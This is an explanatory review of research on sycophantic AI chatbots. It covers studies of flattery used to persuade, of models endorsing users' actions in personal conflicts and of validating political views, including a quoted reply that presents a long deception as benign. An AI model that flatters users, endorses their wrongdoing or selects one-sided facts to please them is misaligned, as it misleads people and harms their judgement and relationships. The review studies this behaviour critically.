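The researchers used another model, GPT-5.5, to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the chatbot disagreed with a participant, its odds of persuading them were 1.8 times as high if it complimented their intelligence or reasoning, after accounting for other tactics. That would correspond to persuading about 65% of people instead of 50%.

The chatbot may have complimented people who were already changing their minds. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at its first message and accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic linked to success, and the odds of success were 2.5 times as high when the chatbot used it. This is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. A chatbot also doesn't need flattery to persuade. On the same questions, GPT-5 was highly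 persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat better at resisting the chatbot. It persuaded people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait about four percentage points less often. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability initially answered more questions on those subjects correctly, but were no harder to persuade. Similarly, in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge higher were no better at judging a model's answers.

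Several features of the experiments may have made people perform worse than they would in daily life. Participants earned nothing for being right and were not allowed to look anything up. The students in the first experiment averaged just over a minute per conversation. All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. Five conversations in one sitting also can't show what people learn over months, and there is some evidence that frequent chatbot users cope better with slanted advice.

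Real chatbots also differ greatly from an adviser that is wrong every time. Deliberate falsehoods may be easier or harder to spot than the sincere-sounding mistakes of a chatbot that is usually right. An adviser that is always wrong should be the easiest to identify because it makes so many errors, whereas a chatbot that is wrong once in 20 answers gives users far fewer errors to learn from.

The design also removed a clue that people normally rely on, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, whatever its record.

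### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why agreement can be a sensible guide when there is no feedback. Suppose that a user and an adviser answer questions with two options, and that their errors are independent, so that one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, then:

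P(they agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a user is right 60% of the time and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, both are right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of questions and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so they agree on 56%. An independent adviser who is right only 60% of the time agrees with the same user on 52%. A user who prefers the adviser who agrees with them more often therefore chooses the better one.

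Suppose another adviser is a flatterer who agrees with the user on every question. The flatterer is right on 60% of them, as often as the user.

| Adviser | Agrees with the user | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, fairly weak | 52% | 60% |
| Independent, good | 56% | 80% |
| Independent, never wrong | 60% | 100% |
| Flatterer | 100% | 60% |

If the user judges advisers by how often they agree with him, the flatterer looks much better than the good adviser, even though the flatterer never corrects a mistake. No independent adviser can agree as often, because even one who is never wrong agrees with this user on only 60% of questions.

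Agreement is also a weak signal when the adviser is independent. The formula implies that each additional percentage point of adviser accuracy raises agreement by 2a − 1 points. That is 0.8 points for a user who is right 90% of the time, so good advisers soon stand out, but only 0.2 points for a user who is right 60% of the time. For a user who is guessing, it is zero, and good and bad advisers agree with them equally often. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were close to guessing over the full set of 30 questions, so they would have learned almost nothing from counting agreements even if the researchers had not held agreement constant.

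The rule therefore works when users do clearly better than chance, the adviser's errors are independent of theirs, and users have enough questions to compare. Pescetelli and Yeung tested it under roughly these conditions. Their 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers over 500 trials. Participants were right about 71% of the time, and each adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The more accurate advisers influenced participants more, and participants who received no feedback on individual trials did not differ reliably from those who did.

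The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right about 80% of the time but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80%. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no reliable effect on these ratings. It did have a small effect on how much the advice influenced them. Even with feedback, people somewhat favored advisers who agreed with them.

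In other experiments, people favoured agreeing advisers less. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between two advisers after getting to know both. In one experiment with the dots task, the accurate adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time, and these figures were reversed for the agreeable adviser. Without feedback, participants chose the agreeable adviser 46% of the time on average, though some always chose one adviser and some always chose the other. In a version with questions about the dates of historical events, they chose the agreeable adviser 51% of the time without feedback but only 17% with it. So without feedback, not everyone preferred the agreeable adviser, but as a group people chose the accurate one only about as often as they would have by picking at random.

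The same research shows that agreement can be a weak clue to an adviser's accuracy. In another version of the dates task, participants were right 59% of the time. The accurate adviser agreed with them on about 55% of questions, and the inaccurate one on about 52%. Each adviser answered 15 questions during the learning phase, so the expected difference was less than one agreement. Without feedback, participants showed no preference for the more accurate adviser.

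### Confidence and other clues

People can judge an adviser better than by counting agreements if they give more weight to questions they feel sure about. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. A person who is certain of an answer has good reason to doubt an adviser who disagrees, but learns little from a disagreement over a guess. This works only if the person's confidence tracks their accuracy, and without feedback it may not. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts and judged which one an AI had written. Those who received no feedback did worse than chance when they were most certain, while those who received feedback did much better when they were certain. Average confidence was about the same in both groups.

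Weighting agreement by confidence does not protect users from an adviser that shares their mistakes. In their third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung used three advisers that were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more often when participants were right and confident, and less often when they were right but unsure. Without feedback, participants rated this adviser the most competent. With feedback, they rated it the least competent, perhaps because it added least to what they already knew.

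Chatbots may break the rule in both ways. A sycophantic chatbot adjusts its answer to the user's stated opinion, so its errors are not independent of the user's. A chatbot may also have learned the same popular misconceptions as the user from human writing, and so agree even if the user has not stated an opinion. Users can reduce the first problem, but not the second, by asking a question before giving their opinion.

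An adviser's answers sometimes contain clues to their quality, even without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback when the advice was a date with a range around it. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, and one whose range covers nine centuries is obviously unsure. A choice between two options gives much less information, and a chatbot can offer plausible reasons for a wrong choice.

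People may not need feedback on every answer if they are told how often an adviser has been right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, with help from a machine-learning model. For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases that most people felt sure about and had the model agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants who knew nothing about the model's accuracy relied on it more in later cases if it had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, participants learned after the first 20 predictions that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. However, someone has to calculate such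 a figure from cases with known answers.

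## Personal conflicts: one-sided advice that seems objective

Advice about a family quarrel can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when people ask a chatbot for such advice. News reports have cited the article as evidence that people can't tell a flattering chatbot from one that isn't.

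### How often chatbots side with the user

In 2025 the researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

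GPT-4o labelled the replies according to whether they approved or disapproved of what the user had done. The researchers then calculated an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

Replies that did neither openly do not count.

The article's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* likewise described a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time and the average model did so about 87% of the time, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. A 49% increase from 39% would be only 58%.

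On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts that the community condemned, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes the figure of 49 as covering both sets, and the average of 48 and 51 is 49.5.

Most replies to the advice requests contained no open verdict. Counts in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) imply that the models openly approved in about 25% of all their replies and people in 12%, while the models openly disapproved in 3% and people in 19%. The larger difference was therefore in open disapproval, which the models rarely expressed.

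The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the models had to reply with only a verdict, and a model that picked verdicts at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The set also contained no posters whom the community had cleared, so it can't be used to test whether the models could tell posters who were in the wrong from those who weren't. When the models could reply freely, their endorsement rate was 56%. On the harmful statements, it averaged 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with no human rate for comparison.

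Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that people flatter one another too, and that popular online comments may not reflect how they respond in real life (exchange quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because people often see AI as neutral. A close friend might take the user's side as often as a chatbot does, but the user usually knows that the friend is on their side.

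### The three experiments

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. In each dispute, the community had condemned the poster but GPT-4o had defended them. In one, a man reveals his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's Christmas gathering, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either defended or criticised the poster, in a warm or a neutral style. In the second experiment, another 801 people read the neutral-style replies. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

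The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The conflicts were fairly mild, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. The flattering version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were instructed to be polite and empathetic.

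Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings after flattering replies differed from ratings after critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage.

| Rating | Vignettes, style varied | Vignettes, supposed author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right | +2.04 (+62%) | +1.53 (+43%) | +1.04 (+25%) |
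| Willing to make amends | −1.45 (−28%) | −1.03 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. For the real conflicts, the researchers measured only what people said they were willing to do.

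Participants in the live chats preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality and said they were more likely to return to it (by 0.61 points). They also had more trust in its competence (by 0.43 points) and integrity (by 0.45 points).

However, participants' trust in a reply was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Those who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it swayed both groups about equally. A warm style also made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict.

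### Did participants think the flattering chatbot was objective?

According to Stanford Report, participants called both kinds of AI objective "at the same rate", which suggests that they could not tell when one was being too agreeable. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers asked participants to rate how objective the replies were, and participants rated both kinds about the same. The published comparison is less direct than either account implies.

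After the first vignette experiment and the live chats, participants wrote a few sentences about their reaction, and GPT-4o labelled whether each comment described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of comments on flattering replies and 8% of comments on critical ones did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Some people praised the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", or for its "honest assessment". But more than nine in ten participants in each group didn't mention objectivity, and the researchers hadn't asked them about it, so they describe this as a limited exploratory analysis.

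Participants did rate objectivity in the experiment that varied the supposed author, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had more effect on those who considered its source objective. This may not mean that an appearance of objectivity makes flattery more persuasive. The researchers did not assign perceived objectivity at random, and naive realism would lead people to call a reply objective because it had convinced them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which participants rated objectivity from 1 to 7 after a live chat, but all of them talked to the flattering version.

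This kind of flattery is probably hard to spot, partly because chatbots rarely wrote that the user was "right". In an example from Stanford Report, a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship without money in the picture. The sentence reads like a case report and contains no compliment, but it presents a long deception as a kind of inquiry and leaves out what the girlfriend might think of it.

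The flattering chatbot typically made such omissions in the live chats, considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. A user could notice this only by thinking of the other person's side without prompting from the chatbot.

Even readers with no stake in a conversation find it hard to tell implicit approval from neutrality. Two trained students checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels for the advice requests and harmful statements. They agreed with each other on 84% of replies when the choice was between open approval and disapproval, but on only 49% when they also had to separate implicit approval from neutrality.

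### Two one-sided chatbots

Neither chatbot in the live experiment was balanced. One approved of whatever the user had done, and the other condemned it. The researchers also chose the kinds of dispute in which reasonable people could support either party, so participants who considered the two chatbots equally objective might have been right. The vignettes are a better test because the critical replies at least matched the community's verdict, though a reply can do that without weighing both sides.

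Flattered and criticised users may also have made similar numbers of favourable comments for different reasons. Flattered users might call a chatbot fair because it shares their view of the quarrel, while criticised users might call it fair because it is obviously not trying to please them. GPT-4o was instructed to count "not simply siding with the user" as a mention of objectivity. The totals could therefore be equal even if every user had noticed which side their chatbot took.

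The participants who didn't mention objectivity may not have thought about it, which is different from looking for bias and failing to find it. If so, a direct question might be enough to correct the oversight. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford Report that users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic".

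It is also unclear how much of the effect on people's judgement came from flattery. The flattering chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, or the critical one may have made them less sure. The experiments could not separate the two because they had no neutral chatbot or group without AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

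The researchers make a good case that the flattering chatbot was realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at similar or nearly similar rates when given the same conversations. The comparison chatbot was less realistic, because few people would otherwise have consulted one instructed to condemn them. The researchers also warn that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but their experiments can't test this. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot might ask a loyal friend or brood over the quarrel alone.

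### Choosing between chatbots

Two of the same researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, later worked on experiments that included a neutral chatbot, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's replies without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. These are not the outcomes that Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that the earlier study's critical chatbot may have produced part of the difference they found.

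A longer experiment, with 1,364 people over three weeks, had similar results. Participants had up to 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while another group had none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their intellectual humility was also no lower than the neutral group's.

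Flattery still had some effects compared with a neutral chatbot. People found the flattering chatbot more helpful, felt it understood them better, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

When the researchers asked participants how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them, the answers broadly matched how it was designed to respond. So people can recognise validation when asked about it, but they may still not know whether they deserve it.

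In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles. Each person described a situation they wanted advice on and spent three turns discussing it with each chatbot, in random order and without labels. They then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the flattering one to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. At least some users connected objectivity with being challenged when they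 could compare several replies to the same problem.

These answers don't show that people thought the flattering chatbot's advice was poor. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants rated flattering replies better than critical ones. The choice was also about which conversation to continue, and a person might enjoy talking to one chatbot but prefer another's judgment of who was wrong.

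## Political discussion: agreement taken for absence of bias

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just discussed politics with a chatbot whether it was biased. Cheng and colleagues did not ask this of people who had discussed a personal conflict.

In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o about gun control. One group used the chatbot without special instructions. The researchers instructed it to validate the perspectives of participants in a second group, and to question the beliefs of those in a third and open them up to other perspectives. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment used the same design with 1,019 people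 and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the samples were fairly evenly split between Democrats and Republicans.

Compared with the control group, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, meaning further from the middle of the scale, and the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The validating chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. Iyer (2025) quotes these figures in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation.

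The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer concludes that the default model did not behave like the sycophantic one. That may be true for gun control, but the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than two or three points. The same model can behave differently on other subjects, since the ordinary GPT-4o flattered users in the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. Some observers expect chatbots to moderate political views. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), the data editor of the Financial Times has argued that they tend to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement.

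### Ratings of bias

Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. If they had been judging balance, they should have seen both as biased, since the position each took depended on the user's opinion. The disagreeing chatbot arguably had the more balanced instructions, because it was supposed to introduce perspectives the user had left out.

A chatbot that questions everything a person says may well seem to have an agenda. One that affirms everything follows an equally fixed pattern, but participants did not treat this as a fault. They had little chance to notice the pattern, because each talked to only one chatbot and could not see it affirm the opposite opinion for someone else. People who can compare chatbots may judge differently, as some did when Ibrahim and colleagues let them try three styles.

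People also enjoyed the validating chatbot more and preferred it when they had a choice. It made them more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### One-sided facts and validation

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of the validating chatbot's behaviour changed attitudes. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and created two versions of both the validating and the disagreeing chatbots. One version supplied facts about the topic, while the other only validated or disagreed.

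People who talked to the validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. The comparison does not show how much of the difference in extremity came from facts that supported the user's view and how much from facts that challenged it.

In this experiment, the selection of facts made attitudes more extreme, and compliments did not. A user who wants to guard against flattery will probably look out for compliments, but the selection of facts is much harder to see, because each fact may be true and people usually know fewer of the facts that support the other side.

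### The hostile media effect

Psychologists had found a similar pattern in judgements of the news. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same six American television news segments, 36 minutes in total, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Lebanon. Christian militiamen had entered the camps, and much of the coverage concerned Israel's share of the responsibility. Of the students, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed.

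| Students' judgement | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that partisans may agree about what a programme contains but disagree about what would be fair. Ross later told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will consider someone who calls it grey to be biased. The second is that partisans perceive or remember different content, and the students' very different estimates of favourable and unfavourable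 references support this. Students on both sides who considered themselves better informed about the events saw more bias.

The effect seems to require strong feelings. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. But of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. The researchers then showed newspaper and magazine articles to supporters of the two main candidates, few of whom felt strongly about the election by then, and found no general tendency to see the articles as biased against their side.

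The ratings of the disagreeing chatbot fit this older pattern, but the validating chatbot has no real counterpart in broadcasting. A news programme is the same for everyone, so it can't confirm the views of both sides. During the 1980 campaign, *Time* magazine printed two letters about one article on Ronald Reagan. The first called it a "hatchet job", and the second asked why the magazine had not simply endorsed him. A chatbot that adapts to each reader could have satisfied both of them.

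### Slant that both parties see

Accusations of bias are weak evidence about a source when two sides allege opposite slants, and stronger evidence when they agree. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies. Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven, so many Democrats recognised a slant towards their own side.

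A simple model shows why this agreement matters. Let s be an answer's slant, with positive numbers meaning left, and suppose that partisanship shifts people's perception by an equal distance d in opposite directions:

Republicans perceive s + d

Democrats perceive s − d

The distortions cancel out, so the average of the two is s. If Democrats also perceive a left slant, s − d is above zero, so the slant is larger than the distortion.

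Averaging the ratings of two opposing sides can mislead if one side distorts more than the other. In the study of television news, the average of the two partisan ratings is (2.9 + 6.7) / 2 = 4.8, almost exactly fair. But the neutral students' rating was 3.8, so they saw some bias against Israel. If they were right, the pro-Arab students' ratings were off by 2.9 points and the pro-Israeli students' by only 0.9, and averaging the two sides would have hidden the slant.

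The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people compared anonymous answers head-to-head and perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Both parties could share a mistaken belief about AI, for instance that all AI from Silicon Valley leans left, but a general belief can't explain that difference. The companies' reputations also can't explain why xAI's models came second for left-leaning slant, since their owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI.

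The group later repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models, and that xAI's Grok now had the most slant. These studies used human readers to judge slant, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have used AI models to judge political balance in their own tests.

A later Washington Post test used a different measure, checking whether six leading models presented both sides when answering political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. These results match how readers had perceived those companies' earlier models. The results for DeepSeek match less closely, because readers in the first study had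 found its models close to neutral, while the Post found a strong left slant in a newer one.

Such results depend on how researchers ask. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on ChatGPT. Without the word limit, 62% of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and without any of the Post's general instructions, 34% did. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that standard political questionnaires partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. If so, a conservative who has made their views clear may see less of the left slant than these tests suggest.

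This could help to explain why Democrats noticed a friendly slant in the survey, while users of the validating chatbot called it unbiased. Survey respondents read answers to other people's questions and could compare each answer with another. Some of the slant was also fairly obvious. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that the United States should abolish it, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

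### Do people want neutral answers?

Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant, and takes this as evidence that Americans don't want political flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred validation, but the alternative was a chatbot that challenged them. Both findings could be true, since a person might like a balanced answer best, an agreeable one second and a hostile one least.

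The quality ratings are also ambiguous, because people who agree with an answer may call it both good and unbiased. The first study provides stronger evidence. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to consider using the model.

An answer can seem neutral without being balanced. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", but a chatbot could use those words while choosing facts that favor one side. Some questions also have a clear answer. In February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, which Hall cites as a failure caused by insisting on neutrality in every case.

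### Noticing bias and resisting it

Even people who notice a slant may be influenced by it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing that it might be biased. In one task, they asked it about little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot.

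Participants shifted their budgets toward the chatbot's bias, even when it opposed their own politics. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Opinions on the little-known topics generally moved with the bias too. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved members of both parties in a liberal direction.

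The biased chatbots emphasised different considerations from the neutral one, such as the safety of citizens or help for vulnerable residents, but did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques. This difference in emphasis resembles the one-sided choice of facts in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues. It may be especially hard to notice on an unfamiliar topic, and more than 80% of participants began the opinion task by asking what the topic was.

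Afterwards, 54% of the people with a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the neutral chatbot's users said the same. It also combines people whose chatbot shared their politics with people whose chatbot opposed them, so it can't show whether users are more likely to miss bias that matches their own views.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between people who noticed the chatbot's bias and people who did not. This is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help. Only about 100 people noticed, or roughly 25 for each combination of party and slant, and the researchers warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also asked about bias only after the conversations, so people whom the chatbot had persuaded may have been less inclined to call it biased,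 which would make noticing look more protective than it was. The most heavily slanted conversations may also have been both the easiest to recognize as biased and the most persuasive, which would hide any protective effect. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed less affected, but only in a few of the comparisons.

Chatbots can influence political opinions even when no one tells them to be biased. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a study in which people read either Wikipedia entries or GPT-4o summaries about little-known historical events. The summaries were written in response to a neutral request, but they moved readers in a liberal direction compared with Wikipedia.

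In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether suspicion protects people by creating it before a conversation with a chatbot. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

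Among people who saw no message about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the strongest one. People who had read the strongest message also wrote more and argued more during the conversation. A message that mentioned bias in general, without saying whom it favoured, provoked less resistance.

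People can resist a chatbot that they believe is biased against them, though in this experiment it still had more than two thirds of its usual influence. Their resistance did not help them tell good arguments from bad ones. The chatbot was defending the consensus of economists, and the message about its bias left more people with their misconceptions. The suspicion did not come from anything the chatbot had written, since it had the same instructions in every conversation. Among people who read no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the two parties did not differ significantly among those who had read that it favoured their opponents.

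## Thirty decisions and a number puzzle: when slanted advice helps and when it misleads

People who read that ChatGPT favoured their political opponents resisted its arguments even though they were sound. Allowing for an adviser's slant while keeping the information would be more useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, argue that users do roughly this when making everyday economic choices. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a puzzle in which an ordinary chatbot made people more confident but rarely helped them find the answer.

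### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten decision tasks from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from earlier economic research, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. For example, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, decided how much of $3 to give a stranger, or estimated a tax bill. Most tasks involved a small real payment.

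Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving little or giving a substantial amount. In a third of the tasks, they then decided alone. In the rest, they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, starting with a message that stated their leaning. The ordinary chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and was instructed to be friendly and brief. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

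The researchers listed 201 arguments relevant to the decisions, and another AI model marked which ones came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side.

Such a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though it might be expected to drive them further apart. Among people who decided alone, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much choices typically vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. Its estimated effect was to narrow the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with much sign of a wider gap was pricing two bags of coffee,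 and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

Few experts predicted this result. In a survey of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have influenced their answers. Most of those who predicted a narrower gap also expected stronger flattery to backfire and narrow it further.

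Stronger flattery cancelled the convergence. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning, and the gap in choices was about the same as among people who had no chatbot.

A cautious person and a bold one may be right to invest different amounts, so convergence is not always an improvement. But seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on these the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one reduced them by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the statistical method, and the lower figure could be due to chance. Both chatbots made people more certain of their decisions. In the tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic one raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations and the ordinary one by 0.12.

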